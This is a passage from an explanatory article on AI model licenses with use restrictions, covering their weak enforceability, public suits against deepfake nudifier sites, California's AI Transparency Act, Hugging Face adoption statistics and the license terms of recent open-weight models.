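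People harmed by misuse are in an even weaker position. Mitchell imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and someone uses the new version to harass him online. Mitchell would be neither a party to the license nor an owner of the model, so he would probably have to show that he was an intended third-party beneficiary, meaning that the license was partly for the benefit of people like him. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, raised a similar question when it sued the television maker Vizio, arguing that it could enforce the GPL's source code requirement because it had bought Vizio's televisions.

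Better drafting could close some of these gaps. Mitchell describes a stronger license that would clearly bind users to the bans, require distributors to enforce them and report suspected violations to the original developers, and let victims sue. Even this license couldn't bind someone who downloaded a copy without the license and never agreed to it, unless the weights were under copyright.

Downing objects to such proposals because stricter terms would bring surveillance and less openness. The blood-test example supports her. The company can't report that the clinic is asking about test results unless it monitors the clinic's messages, which contain patients' medical records. To check on every user, a developer would also have to stop letting people download the weights anonymously.

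### Whether the wording is definite enough

Attachment A forbids using a model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others." Downing gives the example of a journalist who disparages a polluter. Suppose the journalist uses a model to help write an entirely accurate article about a factory that poisons a river. The article isn't defamatory, because defamation requires a false statement, but it does disparage the factory's owner. A judge might read "or otherwise harass" to mean that the clause bans disparagement only when it amounts to harassment. An opposing lawyer could reply that the drafters must have had a reason to list disparagement separately. Given this uncertainty, a newspaper's legal department might tell its reporters to avoid the model.

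Henderson and Lemley expect vague terms to face more scrutiny in court and think some highly specific ones may survive. By that standard, the ban on interpreting medical results is among the strongest, since anyone can tell that the clinic has broken it. It is also among the hardest to justify, and they call blanket bans on AI for medical diagnosis "arguably socially harmful." BigCode's narrower ban is easier to justify, but a court would have to decide when a model's advice substitutes for a doctor's.

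### Why developers have not gone to court

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or an injunction (a court order to stop) over a breach of use restrictions. Developers had taken smaller steps. OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

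Violations have been common. People have used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which almost all licenses for models such as Stable Diffusion forbid. Henderson and Lemley call these perfect test cases. They don't think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because some developers are among the largest companies in the world and lawyers might take the worst cases for free. This argument is less convincing for BigScience, which doesn't have a large company's legal budget. Mitchell adds that a licensor can recover only what the violator has, so it may get little more than a promise to stop.

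Evidence of a violation is also hard to get. A licensor can't see what people do with model weights on their own computers. A victim of a fake image may have the image itself but no way of knowing which service made it, let alone which model.

Large developers also have a legal reason to avoid enforcing their terms in court. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. Website owners could use a ruling that such terms are binding against the developers, while a loss could weaken everyone's terms. Henderson and Lemley suspect that companies will enforce their bans on competition long before their bans on harmful use, because their revenue depends on limiting competition.

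The bans can still affect people's behavior without a lawsuit. Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat deters those who read licenses and have something to lose. Henderson and Lemley agree that companies may comply to avoid a long and expensive case, even one they would probably win. They also cite work by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep contracts that no court would enforce. Machine learning researchers tend to take license terms seriously, and many want developers to attach them routinely. A license may therefore help establish what the field considers acceptable.

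The use restrictions mainly influence people who were unlikely to do much harm. A hospital's lawyers may forbid a useful tool, while someone anonymously making fake nudes continues despite the license. The terms can also discourage researchers from testing models for safety, and can mislead policymakers into thinking that someone will act against misuse.

### Public enforcement in California

Public authorities have acted against some misuse that model developers left alone. In 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of 16 websites that invited users to make fake nude images of real women and girls (*City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). According to the city, people had adapted open-source image models for the purpose. The suit relies on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, image-based abuse and child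 pornography, and on California's unfair competition law. The city therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone owns the weights or that the website owners accepted a license.

The city still had to find the owners. Fortune (2024) quoted Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, who expected "an uphill battle" because so many defendants were outside the United States. She thought the city might win by default if the defendants ignored the suit, and might then obtain orders affecting the companies that register domain names.

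The first judgment came on May 30, 2025. San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that one defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. Some domain registrars had also cooperated voluntarily. City Attorney David Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that two defendants had settled and that he expected default judgments against at least three more. Eleven sites had shut down, at least in California. The city has since turned to distributors, sending Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*).

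These results are modest for two years' work, but a licensor would have had to find the same foreign owners and would have had a much weaker claim against them. Like many of OpenRAIL's open source critics, Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators than companies decide which uses to forbid. They acknowledge an important exception for some hate speech and disinformation, which the First Amendment prevents US lawmakers from banning but a private license could forbid if courts were willing to enforce it.

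California has also tried writing license terms into law. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of large generative AI systems to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems produce. The original text, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, made developers require licensees by contract to keep the system able to add the disclosure. A developer who knew that a licensee had removed this capability had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The bill summarized in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* let the state attorney general, a county counsel or a city attorney sue a licensee who kept using it. Developers who broke the rules faced a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day, according to the National Law Review.

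The original act avoided several of OpenRAIL's weaknesses by setting out a specific term, requiring developers to act on violations, and letting government lawyers sue licensees. But its duty to revoke licenses would have been hard to reconcile with the 2022 OpenRAIL-M, whose copyright grant is irrevocable. The duty also applied only when a developer knew about the violation, and developers seldom know what people do with downloaded weights. Henderson and Lemley saw little incentive for anyone to comply.

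Legislators postponed the start of these duties from January to August 2, 2026, and changed them again within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a new law, SB 1000, took effect on September 30. It rewrote the obligations concerning licensees, so the earlier version's 96-hour deadline may no longer apply. SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now covers small developers whose systems are publicly accessible in California. These developers are the least likely to have the staff to monitor their licensees.

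## Who uses these licenses, and who has dropped them

Tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face carry licenses with use restrictions. Many of their developers had little choice, because OpenRAIL licenses require anyone who shares a modified model to keep the restrictions. The share of models under such licenses rose steeply after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, then roughly halved between early 2024 and 2025. Some prominent developers have since moved to ordinary open source licenses, and others have written their own terms combining use restrictions with commercial limits.

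### Two counts of models on Hugging Face

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, found 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face that declared a license in January 2024. RAIL licenses accounted for 24.0% of them, behind Apache 2.0 at 38.1% and ahead of MIT at 17.5%. By downloads, RAIL came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and the Creative Commons licenses.

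A year later the group repeated the exercise on a larger scale. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1,704,180 repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a license. They report that 12.1% used RAIL licenses and 61.5% used open source licenses. They don't say what these are percentages of, but it must be the licensed repositories, because 61.5% of all the repositories would be over a million, more than had any license. This fits *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a separate study of two million models, which found that permissive licenses made up over 60% of those reported.

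| Date | Repositories under RAIL licenses | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | About 78,000 (calculated) | 12.1% |

The number of RAIL repositories nearly doubled between the last two rows, while the total number of licensed repositories almost quadrupled. Only about 8% of the roughly 475,000 licensed repositories that Hugging Face gained used RAIL licenses.

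The two papers also define RAIL differently. In 2024 the researchers counted 3,566 repositories under Meta's Llama 2 license separately, but in 2025 they grouped together all licenses with use restrictions, whether or not they use the RAIL name. Including the Llama 2 repositories raises the earlier share to 26%, so the fall was slightly steeper under a consistent definition. The share of OpenRAIL licenses alone may have fallen even further, but the 2025 paper doesn't report it.

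The abstract of the 2025 paper reports "increasing adoption of these licenses." The number of repositories using them has increased, but the phrase is misleading if it suggests that a growing proportion of developers choose use restrictions. The paper mentions the earlier rise to over 20% but doesn't compare it with the new figure.

Stable Diffusion explains much of the early rise, though nobody has measured how much. Only 209 repositories used RAIL licenses in the month after Stable Diffusion's release, and by January 2024 text-to-image models were the most common type to have them. McDuff and colleagues (2024) attribute the growth to a few well-known projects and models derived from them. The flow-down applied to everyone who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw in a particular style and uploaded the result, so the 41,700 repositories represent far fewer independent decisions to restrict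 use. The later fall is equally hard to interpret, because RAIL's share would shrink if people simply uploaded more language models and fewer variants of Stable Diffusion.

Use restrictions may have become more common among the models people download, even as they became rarer among uploads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licenses allowing open use were losing their share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly to licenses with acceptable use policies, as companies usually call their lists of forbidden uses. Both trends are possible because a few very popular models can account for a large share of downloads while barely affecting the number of repositories.

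### Whether the restrictions reach applications

The flow-down works only if people pass the bans on. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the license labels at each step of 232,270 chains in which a developer trained a Hugging Face model on a dataset and someone else built the model into an application on GitHub. Labels for AI-specific licenses, a category that includes OpenRAIL and Llama, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, compared with 39.0% for copyleft licenses such as the GPL. In most cases the application had a permissive license instead. Of 321 applications that used BigCode's StarCoder and declared a license, 314 had dropped the AI-specific label.

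Not all of these 314 applications violate StarCoder's license. A developer can put their own code under MIT and state elsewhere that the model has separate terms, and an application that merely fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face may not be distributing it. The sample is also unusual because it includes only models whose developers declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Still, someone who checks only the application's license won't learn about the bans, so it is harder to argue that they agreed to them. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had decades to build tools that detect copyleft code, but no comparable tools exist for use restrictions.

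*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), an earlier audit by the same team, covered 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. It reports that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

### The case for standard wording

People may not pass on the bans correctly, partly because the bans vary so much. McDuff and colleagues (2024) collected 77 clauses from seven licenses and sorted them into 22 types. The seven included BigScience's and BigCode's licenses and those for Llama 2 and the robotics platform GRID. Almost all the licenses restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, and most had a clause on privacy, but only some covered military uses.

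Licenses with the same aim can restrict users differently. Llama's policy forbids harassment, abuse, threats and bullying but, unlike BigScience's license, doesn't mention disparagement, so a journalist who uses Llama to criticize a polluter is less likely to violate its terms.

The researchers also interviewed four experienced developers who had released models or software under RAIL licenses. All four thought existing open source licenses did not do enough to ensure responsible use. One wanted to share a model openly but worried about what people would do with it. A roboticist wanted terms about injury and property damage, which a license for a language model might omit. Another developer said licensing was "not our expertise" and the project lacked the resources to write its own terms. The interviews help explain why people adopt these licenses, but the researchers did not speak to anyone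 who had rejected or abandoned one.

McDuff and colleagues concluded that developers should choose from a fixed set of clauses instead of writing their own. This would let a medical project add restrictions that a game developer doesn't need, while keeping the wording of each restriction the same everywhere. The RAIL Initiative's license generator applies this idea, with 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. People used it to create 308 licenses between March 2024 and May 2025, excluding obvious tests (McDuff and colleagues, 2025). More than half covered models, and nearly half covered source code. The chip company AMD used the generator for language models, and the games company Roblox used it for a model that generates 3D objects.

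The results are less encouraging for OpenRAIL in particular. The most popular option was ResearchRAIL, which permits only research use, so even people who sought out a RAIL license often wanted tighter control than OpenRAIL gives. About half the users also customized the list of bans. Fifteen optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations, so the generator can standardize the wording of each ban but not the list.

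IEEE 2840, a standard for responsible AI licensing from the engineering association IEEE, may also make the wording more consistent. McDuff and colleagues mention it as a way to make adoption easier to track. They consider compliance much harder to track, because a code scanner can detect that a program contains a RAIL model but not what people do with it. They suggest a public forum for reporting violations, "fingerprints" that identify a model even after someone has modified it, and watermarks that identify its outputs. These could help the victim of a fake image find out which model produced it. They would be of little use for checking compliance by the clinic in the blood-test example, because it keeps the model's answers in its patients' records.

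### Developers who changed licenses

The most prominent developer to drop use restrictions is the Chinese company DeepSeek. It released its V3 language model in December 2024 under a custom license with a list of forbidden uses much like OpenRAIL's. A month later it released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, under the MIT license. DeepSeek explained in its announcement that non-standard licenses could be harder for developers to understand. In March 2025 it released an updated V3, also under the MIT license.

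DeepSeek's explanation supports part of the argument for standard wording, since DeepSeek blamed the unfamiliar license rather than the bans. But it solved the problem by switching to the MIT license, which is familiar and has no bans. The change also freed people who train new models on R1's answers from the old license's terms, since MIT has no equivalent of OpenRAIL-M's broad definition of a derivative.

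The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, made a similar change to Dolma, a dataset for training language models. It first released Dolma under ImpACT, its own family of licenses, which restricts use and sets tighter limits on sharing riskier material. It then switched to ODC-By, a data license that mainly requires users to credit the source. The institute's OLMo language models, trained on Dolma, are under the Apache 2.0 license. Since Dolma no longer has use restrictions, there is no question of whether models trained on it inherit them.

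McDuff and colleagues (2025) also cite Stable Diffusion, the model that did most to spread OpenRAIL, which they describe as moving from a RAIL license to an open source license and back. The main releases don't fit this account. Stability AI published the weights of version 2 and the later SDXL 1.0 under OpenRAIL++-M, which kept the use restrictions. It released the code for version 2 under MIT, which may explain the confusion. The larger change came in 2024, when Stability AI introduced its own license for version 3. This license still restricts harmful use, but it is no longer open in OpenRAIL's sense, because companies with annual revenue above $1 million must pay for a commercial license.

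McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers hesitate over use restrictions because nobody has standardized them or tested them in court. As a compromise, Microsoft releases its Phi models under an open source license and separately asks users to obey the law and take care with high-risk applications. Users have no legal duty to follow this advice, but a company's lawyers also have no reason to reject the model over it. By contrast, PEReN, a French government body that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licenses forbid unethical use.

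### Licenses of leading open-weight models

Meta's Llama license is often grouped with OpenRAIL because both restrict harmful use. But Llama 2's license also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and forbids using the model to improve competing language models. An OpenRAIL license lets companies of any size use a model, including to improve competing models, as long as everyone keeps the restrictions on harmful use.

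Company licenses of this kind have become common. The law firm Cooley advises businesses in *Unlocking the Weights* that licenses for open-weight models are increasingly customized. Besides setting acceptable use policies, they may limit commercial use or the volume of use, require branding, or forbid training a competing model.

| Model | Date | License |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | Amazon's own, with use restrictions and a revenue limit for hosting companies |
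| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late 2026 | A custom license named after the model |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Meta's own, with commercial limits |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Google's Gemma | As of May 2025 | Google's own, with use restrictions |
| Alibaba's Qwen | As of May 2025 | Open source, without use restrictions |
| DeepSeek's R1 | January 2025 | MIT |

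Meta now uses different licenses for large and small models. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, has the Apache 2.0 license, according to Digital Matters' *Meta's Muse Glimmer Is Apache 2.0 and Runs on One GPU* (2026). The license for the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The announcement discusses misuse in terms of safety training, which Meta extended because it was releasing the weights.

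Amazon's license for Ergo, a model for programming and other multi-step tasks, is closer to OpenRAIL. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), people may use the model commercially, modify, share and sell it, as long as they include the license with every copy and follow the acceptable use policy. The main difference from OpenRAIL is that a company hosting Ergo for others needs a separate contract with Amazon if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in annual revenue from all sources.

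Under these terms, the company in the blood-test example could sell access to Ergo without asking Amazon only while it stayed below that limit. The clinic would have more freedom than under BigScience's license because Amazon doesn't ban medical use. For consequential decisions, Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users. Amazon states that it did not design or test the model for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, so whoever builds the product bears the risk.

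Amazon also forbids deliberately bypassing Ergo's safeguards. It released the model on December 1, 2026, and KIberblick reported that versions without the safeguards were circulating on Hugging Face by the next day.
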